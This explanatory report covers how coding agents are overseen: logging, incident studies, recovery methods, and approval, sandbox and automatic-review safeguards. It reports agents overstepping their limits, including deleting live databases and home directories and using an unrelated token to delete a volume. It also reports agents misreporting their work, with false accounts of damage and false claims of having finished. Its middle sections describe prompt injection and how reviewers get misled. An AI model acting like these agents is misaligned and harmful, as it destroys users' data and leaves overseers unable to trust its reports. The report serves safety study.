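The harness can fill in most of these fields itself. The identifier of the call that started a subagent links the subagent's work to the main agent's, a link that Claude Code's local files already record. Recording both the requested command and the executed one shows whether a hook changed it. If something goes wrong, the remedy depends on whether a person, a standing rule or an automatic check allowed the call, so the record should include that too.

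The last three fields have to come from outside the harness. The harness can record that it started Python, but it needs the operating system or a sandbox to find out which other programs Python started and which files they changed. A network proxy, which relays the machine's traffic, can record the addresses, but encryption normally hides the contents from it. Nothing on the programmer's machine can record what the supplier's server does next, but the programmer could at least see from the entry that a supplier was involved and ask about it.

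A record should also include the tools and skills the agent could have used. Since October 2026, Claude Code's local transcripts have kept the system prompt, tool definitions and parameters of each model request. If the agent never ran the date-checking skill, a programmer can use these to see whether it was available. If it was, its description may need rewriting; otherwise, the problem is in the installation.

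Companies often collect such records centrally with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs, measurements and traces from programs to a monitoring system. A trace arranges operations as a tree, so a subagent's calls appear under the call that started it. Claude Code can export its activity in this form, but Anthropic's changelog shows that the export's usefulness can depend on a single field or event. Until late October, a remote MCP server from a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace could appear in the export as "custom", so an auditor could not tell from that label where the data had gone. On 21 October, Anthropic also introduced an event for calls that a rule or safety check had stopped or flagged, and on 27 October it announced that Claude Code would no longer send it. A company that had built an alarm on that event would have had to notice the announcement, because the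 alarm would also have stayed silent if no calls were being stopped or flagged.

An agent with an unrestricted shell can edit or delete transcripts in the user's folder, so a copy on another machine, which the agent can add to but not change, is better evidence. Claude Code also deletes old session data after a set period, so anyone who may need to investigate an incident months later has to arrange longer storage.

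Fuller records increase the risk of leaks. Transcripts can contain passwords, customers' complaints and confidential code, and each extra copy is another place they can leak from. The harness can remove known secrets before it saves an entry and store large results separately under stricter access controls. Deleting some records is also desirable, but deletion should follow a schedule that the user or company has chosen.

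Software could turn these entries into a short account at the end of the job, so the user doesn't need to read them in this form. The account might read: "Changed 3 files. Ran the tests after the last edit: 42 passed. Contacted 2 outside servers: the package index and the hotel-rates supplier." If each statement linked to the entries behind it, the programmer could see in a few seconds that the setup script had contacted a supplier, and open the details from there.

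## Effects outside the code and the damage reported

A side effect is a change or disclosure that may not appear in the code the user reviews, such as the supplier request inside `setup.py`. An agent can also delete files outside the project, change the machine's settings, expose a password, send an email or spend money.

Many side effects are necessary for the task. Installing a package changes the machine, but the tests may not run without it. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in coding agents, the main criteria for an unintended outcome are that the user did not ask for it, that a careful agent could have done the task without it, and that it violates a normal expectation of safety. For example, a request to clean up may cover the temporary files that the task generated, but not unrelated files in the same folder.

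The damage depends largely on whether anyone notices the effect and whether they can reverse it:

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to notice | The agent deletes a source file that is in the last Git commit | It emails a guest the wrong date, and the guest complains |
| Easy to miss | It makes a private folder readable by every user of the machine | It sends the guest list to the supplier |

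An effect can become irreversible before anyone notices it. If the agent made a folder public, the programmer can make it private again, but this doesn't remove copies that other people have already made. If the agent left a rented server running, the programmer can shut it down but may still have to pay for the time it ran.

People also miss effects that are in plain view. Willison (2025) quoted Claude's analysis of a log of Claude Code deleting most of the files on a user's Mac. The cleanup command listed three project folders and then `~/`, the user's entire home directory.

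### A study of 290 reports

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. After labelling 100 reports by hand, they had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

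Of the reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack, and 83 a flaw not shown to have harmed anyone. The researchers analysed the damage in the 207 reports of harm or attacks, leaving out unknown values. Agents overwrote or otherwise wrote to files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project folder, where a review of the project's code would not reveal it. The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. Users permanently lost some or all of the affected data in 40% of cases, and recovery took substantial effort in another 29%.

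The researchers assigned causes to all 290 reports. A report can have several, so the counts overlap:

| Where the cause lay | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model (168 reports) | Its action did not match what the user wanted | 130 |
| | It did not follow an instruction | 56 |
| | It followed an attacker's instructions | 21 |
| Harness (218 reports) | Its protections failed or did not apply | 147 |
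| | Its fixed access rules did not suit the task | 130 |
| User's review (105 reports) | The user had switched on automatic approval | 80 |
| | The approval request did not show what the command would do | 31 |

In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` but did not escape the character, so it deleted the user's home directory. In 28 of the 56 reports of unfollowed instructions, the instruction was no longer in the context, as happened with the booking site's database rule. A request for approval may also not show a command's effects. For example, the request to approve `python3 setup.py` does not show what running the script would do.

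The harness appears in more reports than the model, but it is not necessarily more dangerous. Many of the 83 reports of flaws without demonstrated harm probably concern faulty protections, which would raise the harness's count.

### What complaints cannot show about frequency

A collection of complaints leaves out the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so it cannot be used to estimate how often agents cause harm or how much automatic approval adds to the risk. Automatic approval was involved in 80 reports, or 28% of the total. That share would suggest that the setting adds risk if only 10% of all agent work used it, but not if 28% did.

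The same problem affects comparisons between products. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but a product with more users, or one whose users report problems publicly, will get more complaints. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known, but the true share is probably lower because harm that nobody notices is rarely reported.

To estimate a rate, researchers have to count attempts as well as failures. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) gave agents a fixed set of tasks and checked whether they changed more than the task required. On coding tasks, the highest rates it recorded were 59.33% for unintended changes to the body of the code and 10.33% for creating unrequested files. A programmer could find most such changes by reviewing the code, so they are better evidence of agents doing too much than of hidden damage.

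Overreach also occurs in real projects. Tang and colleagues describe agents that treated a question about the code as permission to change it. Developers took over the work more often after overreach than after any other kind of failure.

### A filesystem that holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues also built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits between the agent and the user's files. When a command changes or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and shows the agent the result, leaving the original untouched. After each command, the agent receives a list of changed files and can go back to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS can also stop a command before it opens a protected file and ask the user.

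The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in ten tasks. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it treated the damage as part of the task. For example, it saw that a deployment script had deleted the source folder and treated this as normal. The original files were still intact in all 11 tasks with YoloFS, but the experiment did not test whether a user would have noticed the problem in the final review.

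The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted file stood out. An agent might overlook the same deletion after a build that changes thousands of files.

On 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file, Claude Code succeeded in 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. The user had to respond an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Codex without YoloFS succeeded in 100% of the tasks, also with an average of 0.4 responses per task.

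YoloFS can hold back changes only to files. If an agent asks another company's server to delete a database, the request takes effect there.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, an online service whose agent builds and runs applications. The project was under a freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. According to Fortune (2025), it still ran commands that deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent gave Lemkin an account of the damage but wrongly told him that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data himself. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback also covers "any database changes". Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones.

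Alexey Grigorev describes the second case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. It began on 26 February 2026, when he asked Claude Code to deploy a new website. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a state file. He had the new site share a setup with an existing course platform to save perhaps $5–10 a month, although Claude advised against it.

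The state file was on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began creating everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the command and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. Claude unpacked it and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform's live resources.

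Claude then said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev saw the message and thought it sounded logical. The command deleted the platform's network, servers and database, which held two and a half years of coursework. He found out when the site went down. The automatic snapshots had disappeared too, but Amazon's support staff found one that he could not see and restored it after 24 hours.

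Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake started the chain of events but by itself only produced duplicates. The deletion became dangerous once Terraform had the file that listed the real platform. Grigorev could see the command, but its wording didn't show what it would delete.

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was using the code editor Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent the request with `curl`.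 The token was meant for managing web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The volume contained live data, and deleting it took nine seconds.

Crane does not say whether he could see the command before it ran. The most recent backup he could find was three months old, so he spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the database. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also reported an apparently full recovery.

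Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Railway's website already let users undo a deletion within 48 hours, and the company has since extended this to deletions requested by programs (Railway, 2026).

Crane calls the agent's explanation a confession. In it, the agent lists the rules it broke and says it guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. But the model wrote this afterwards, in answer to a question, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

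### Instructions from strangers

Tool results share the context window with the user's request, so the model may follow an instruction in a web page, a file or a reply from an outside server as though it came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection when someone plants the instruction on purpose. Prompt injection was the cause in the 21 reports where the model followed an attacker's instructions, and some of these attacks leaked secrets.

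A user can also authorize such instructions without meaning to. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give the example of asking an agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which lets whoever wrote the file decide what the agent should do. They argue that automatic checks cannot reliably separate hostile instructions from legitimate ones in open-ended work, partly because the user's request is often too vague to show which are legitimate.

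Text in a file can strongly affect what an agent does even when no attacker wrote it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Codex CLI rewrote working code to match an outdated `AGENTS.md` in 20 of 80 runs. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Claude Code never rewrote existing code in this experiment, and Codex CLI stopped doing so after the researchers added a one-sentence instruction to follow the code. Agents are supposed to obey instruction files, so the result does not show how often they would obey instructions on a web page.

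Each outside tool adds people the programmer has to trust. When the booking agent searches the help desk, the programmer relies on the company that runs the MCP server and on everyone who can write a report, including guests. Using a public skill means trusting its author, whose instructions enter the conversation and whose scripts may run on the programmer's machine. The author of a skill or server can also change it after the programmer has checked it.

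Limiting a tool's access reduces the possible damage. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong resource, so he overstates the protection when he says the server's fixed list of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

### What recovery methods leave out

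| Method | What it does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | Restores committed versions of files | Uncommitted work, ignored files, files outside the repository |
| Snapshot | Returns a disk or database to an earlier moment | Later changes, including good ones |
| Backup | Restores data from a separate copy | Anything newer than the copy |
| Dry run | Shows planned changes before they happen | Restores nothing, and may miss effects |

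Git stores its history in a folder inside the project, where an agent can damage it along with the other files. In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files. The agent was rebuilding a test environment and followed links into folders of live files, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The Git history couldn't be recovered either. The story rests on a Reddit post that no longer exists. A copy of the repository on another machine would have preserved every commit the developer had pushed to it.

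Snapshots can disappear along with the database they protect, as Grigorev's seemed to. He has since added backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, a program also creates a database from the latest backup and runs a query on it to check that the backup works.

Railway's documentation warns that restoring a backup deletes any newer backups. It also describes point-in-time recovery, which uses a log of database changes to restore the database to any moment the log covers. This helps when the damage happened between two backups.

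A safeguard against one kind of deletion may not cover another. In the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the same kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The reply called these "two very different scenarios", because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole volume and Railway keeps a snapshot for that case.

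A dry run helps only if someone reads its output. Terraform can list its planned changes, but Grigorev let the agent run both the plan and the changes without reading the list himself. A plan can also go out of date. Any plan made before Claude swapped the state files would have been out of date after the swap. Many scripts, including the booking site's `setup.py`, have no dry run.

If `setup.py` had sent the guest list to the supplier, none of these methods could undo that. The team could replace any password in the list, ask the supplier to delete its copy and warn the guests.

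## Approvals, sandboxes and automatic review

If `setup.py` sends the guest list to the supplier, nobody can take it back, so a safeguard has to stop the upload before it happens. Coding agents have four kinds:

- A permission prompt asks the user to allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs.
- A standing rule allows or forbids a whole class of actions in advance.
- A sandbox is an enforced limit on which files, processes and network addresses the agent's commands can reach.
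- In automatic review, a second model decides whether a proposed action may run.

### The same command under each safeguard

Suppose the agent proposes `python3 setup.py`, and the script would upload the guest list to the supplier. A permission prompt shows the command and waits for approval, but it doesn't show what the command would do, as in some of the 290 damage reports. The programmer knows that guests' names must never go to the supplier, but can't apply that knowledge without opening the file.

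A standing rule may remove the prompt. If the programmer once chose "always allow" for commands that begin with `python3`, the harness runs the script immediately. They probably had a different script in mind when they made that rule. A rule blocking `python3` would prevent the upload, but it would also stop every other Python script in the project.

In a sandbox, the script starts but can connect only to addresses the sandbox permits. The limit applies to the running processes, so the wording of the command makes no difference. But the sandbox has no information about the task. If it permits the supplier's address so that the site can download prices, the script can send the guest list there too.

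With automatic review, the second model reads the programmer's request and judges whether the command fits it. It has to infer the programmer's intention from the conversation, which won't include restrictions they never typed. Whether it can detect the upload depends on what else it receives. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code's reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. The reviewer therefore has the text of `setup.py` if the agent wrote it during the session, but only the file's name if it was already in the repository. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's reviewer also receives shortened tool results and can run read-only queries. It may therefore be able to inspect the script.

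### How Claude Code and Codex combine them

In Claude Code's auto mode, reading, searching and edits to project files, which version control can reverse, need no review. The user's narrow permission rules still apply, but the harness ignores any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that permits all `python3` commands. Shell commands, web fetches, MCP calls and new subagents normally go to the reviewer.

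The review has two stages. A fast check leans towards blocking, and only the actions it flags go to a slower check, where the model reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the fast check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two checks together wrongly blocked 0.4%. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

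The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but in Claude Code's auto mode a second model normally decides. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several paid plans on 14 August 2026. From version 2.1.283, it is the starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Codex relies more on its sandbox. The agent works freely inside it and asks for approval when a command needs something outside. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode that keeps the same sandbox but has a reviewing agent handle these requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's network policy for its own staff, which allows expected addresses, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

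### Four forms of oversight

Developers also oversee agents in ways that involve no approval. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found four forms of oversight:

| Form | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Wrote standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions | They knew little about how the agent worked and felt they had little control |
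| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into small parts | They could not tell how much detail the agent needed |
| Live monitoring | Glanced at logs or reasoning, and stopped the agent if necessary | An agent that had gone wrong was hard to redirect |
| Later review | Read the changes and ran tests | They had not written the code, and each correction meant reviewing it again |

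Rules and sandboxes are limits set beforehand, whereas a permission prompt requires developers to briefly monitor the agent while it works, which these developers rarely did. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers assigned small tasks that finished quickly. Some also treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, although an agent can depart from its plan.

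Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as do all three researchers. The interviews took place before agents commonly worked unattended for hours, so developers may monitor them differently now. The researchers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the four forms partly reflect their questions.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of all respondents, 64% often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

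Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. But developers who inspected line-by-line changes were more careful with four types of action, including destructive commands.

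Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Those who had heard of a problem may have been watching the agent's output instead, but the survey can't establish the cause.

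Among respondents, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, and 53% restricted the agent's access. Only 20% logged or audited its actions, although 57% said they watched its output and stepped in when needed. The agent's own report was not always reliable, since 41% often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

An agent's autonomy depended more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in reported autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1%. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not compensate with more safeguards, and they tended to approve more actions without close review.

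Supervision takes effort even when the agent saves work. Of the developers surveyed, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The researchers also asked what would make developers grant agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned limits on the agent, a way to see what it does, or a way to undo its actions.

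The survey relied on developers' own accounts of their habits. Approving a familiar, low-risk command without close review can be sensible, and the researchers did not ask which actions people had already allowed through standing rules. They discarded about three quarters of the submissions from one recruitment channel, mainly because people had finished too quickly. The main estimates were in the same direction in both channels.

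### What approval rates say about attention

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, a habit known as approval fatigue.

The figure is weak evidence of this on its own. If 97% of proposed commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. The rejected plans suggest that users engage more with a proposal they can read and change. They don't show that users spot danger well, since people may reject a plan just because they want a different design. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because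 it was about to run a risky command.

Users' settings are better evidence that they find approval prompts tiresome. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed any Python or Node code. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

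Anthropic also tested attention directly. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job in a prepared environment. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then had auto mode judge the same commands:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
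|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with the length of the session.

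The testers had less reason to be careful than most users. The code was not theirs and the project was not real, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what, and probably concentrated on the coding. The reviewing model only had to look for danger. A reviewer that judges mainly by the text also has an advantage when commands are clearly dangerous.

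Anthropic wanted to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. It did not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-block rate comes from an earlier test on different data. The gap is so wide that correcting for these problems would probably narrow it but not reverse it, at least for obvious dangers in a long session.

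The comparison of real sessions is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they could differ even if the modes were equally dangerous. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of them with serious harm. If the safety systems flagged all 24 in each mode, but flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

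### OpenAI's figures for Auto-review

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an example based on OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. OpenAI puts the usual reduction in prompts at roughly 200-fold.

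Interrupting users less often helps only if the reviewer refuses the right actions. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. It refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went beyond its task. It also refused 99.3% of artificial prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowered that rate to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious. OpenAI built the reviewer and ran these tests, and artificial cases may be easier to recognize than real ones.

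Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review gives no guarantee, because they found ways to mislead it in their own tests. It is also not designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, and it does not review what happens inside the sandbox.

An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested both companies' products for Anthropic with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. Auto-review cut the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Anthropic's models resisted nearly all of these attacks on their own, so the test shows little about what auto mode's reviewer adds.

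### Tests by outside researchers

Automatic review does much worse when the user's request doesn't make clear what the agent may do. Anthropic had already found signs of this in 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its task. The reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it could take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history.

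*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode. Its 128 tasks made the goal clear but deliberately left the target, the extent or the risk unspecified. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because some actions did not require review. Among the actions it did review, the reviewer missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 31.9% of those that were permitted.

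Yang and colleagues used the same tasks in November to test newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files it may delete. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files. The reviewers approved 54% of the forbidden actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. None of the three reviewers blocked forbidden actions at a significantly higher rate than permitted ones.

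Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that neither the request nor any earlier tool result contained. Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and had each product judge the same actions again:

| | Forbidden actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
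| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The rows can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions. Claude Code's 67% differs from the earlier 54% because its reviewer was inconsistent, approving 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 forbidden actions in three rounds of checking.

Switching to a stronger reviewing model did not solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code then approved slightly more forbidden actions. Claude Code approved fewer, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict in the second stage, which the harness treats as a block. Some errors also remained after the limits were clear. Codex's reviewer sometimes identified an action as unauthorized but approved it because it judged the likely damage to be small.

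The agents themselves also behaved better with clear limits. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. The added limits came from the benchmark's answers and were complete, whereas a real user may forget one. The original requests were deliberately vague, so the high error rates do not predict how often reviewers fail in ordinary work.

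### Judging what a command does

Even when a limit is clear, the reviewer can lack the facts to apply it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which is meant to delete old build files and rebuild the program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it may remove only the build files in one folder but the source code and Git history in another. A reviewer that reads only the command cannot tell which will happen.

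The Caper system runs the agent's command in a container without network access and keeps a snapshot of the earlier state. It then gives a reviewing model a short report of the files the command changed, the protected files it read and the connections it attempted. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, each paired with a harmless version that used the same command. In Claude Code, damage occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode and in 6.9% when Caper replaced it. Caper blocked the command in 2.0% of the harmless versions, and auto mode in 3.9%. Both used GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model instead of the one Anthropic supplies, so the 62.7% does not measure auto mode as users have it. The researchers also built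 these tasks to show the kind of damage Caper looks for. On another group's benchmark, the difference was smaller, at 14.8% with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper.

The reports mattered more than extra conversation. In the researchers' own harness, the reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions when it had the full conversation but no report, and 1.0% when it had both. The reports raised the cost per task from $0.017 to $0.019.

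For `setup.py`, such a report could list the guest file and the attempted connection to the supplier. But a script may behave differently the next time it runs. Caper, like YoloFS, also can't reverse a request that has reached another company's server, so the network stays off during the trial.

### When people write the rules themselves

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three approval methods in a study of 113 people with no software background. Each person supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

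| | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets four rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so it made no mistakes on them. People then approved 46% of them.

With rules, people could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. The rules blocked significantly less than having people approve or reject each action. The difference between the rules and the model's method was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. People felt equally in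 control with all three methods.

Some of these approvals may have been real consent, since a traveller may be happy to buy $12 insurance that the assistant suggests unprompted. Nobody's money was at stake, and the study did not involve coding agents. The people asked to approve each action did far better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because supervising was their only task and they saw only 18 prompts. The two groups also reviewed actions that were too different for a direct comparison.

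### The case for human approval

Wang, Li and Tian argue that human participation is necessary because a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user wants, and even a perfect model can't infer a fact that appears nowhere in its input. They add that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate a reviewing model.

They also argued from industry practice. Of the 21 production agent systems they had examined by April 2026, 15 asked for approval during a run, and they found none that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intention. This argument is much weaker now that Codex offers such a review and Claude Code uses one by default. Anthropic's staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

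Yang and colleagues' results support the argument about missing information, since nearly all the forbidden actions broke an unstated rule. But stating the rule once at the start fixed most of the errors, so the user's knowledge did not have to come through permission prompts. Wang, Li and Tian themselves call current approval methods broken, because one request to reorganize some code can produce dozens of prompts.

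### The case for automatic review

A reviewing model can examine the hundredth command as closely as the first. It can be useful even if a careful expert would do better, because users who tire of approval prompts often switch them off or write very broad rules, so the realistic alternative may be no review at all.

Agents may do more when no person has to approve their actions, which would give the automatic reviewer more chances to miss something. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116. At those rates, agents would have to propose nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for auto mode to let through as many as the testers did. But this calculation applies only to obvious dangers. With vague requests, auto mode approved more than half of the forbidden actions, and none of these studies measured how many of the same actions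 a developer would have stopped.

A reviewing model can also make the same mistake as the agent, such as counting a colleague's files among the "old experiment files" to be deleted. A sandbox would still prevent the deletion if the agent's account had no access to those files, which is a reason to keep the sandbox when a model takes over the approvals.

### Decisions that still need a person

The user has to state what the agent may access, because neither a sandbox nor a second model can supply a limit the user hasn't expressed. The best time to do this is before the work starts, when the user is already reading the plan. For the booking site, the programmer could write, "Use the test database only, and send no guest data to other companies." The sandbox could then block the production database, and the reviewing model could apply the rest of the instruction.

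While an agent is working, a person is most useful when an action is hard to reverse and whether it is acceptable depends on something nobody has written down. This can be true of deleting live data, publishing code, paying for a service or sending customers' details to another company. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

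Asking people less often will not be enough to make them decide well. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, and Yan's participants approved nearly half of the unrequested actions that a model had picked out for them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest showing people what an action will change, but present the benefit as a hypothesis for future studies.

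On the booking site, `setup.py` could run in a sandbox without an approval prompt until it tried to connect to the supplier. The harness could then show the programmer a question they could answer without opening the script: "This script has read the guest list and is trying to contact the hotel-rates supplier. Allow the connection?"
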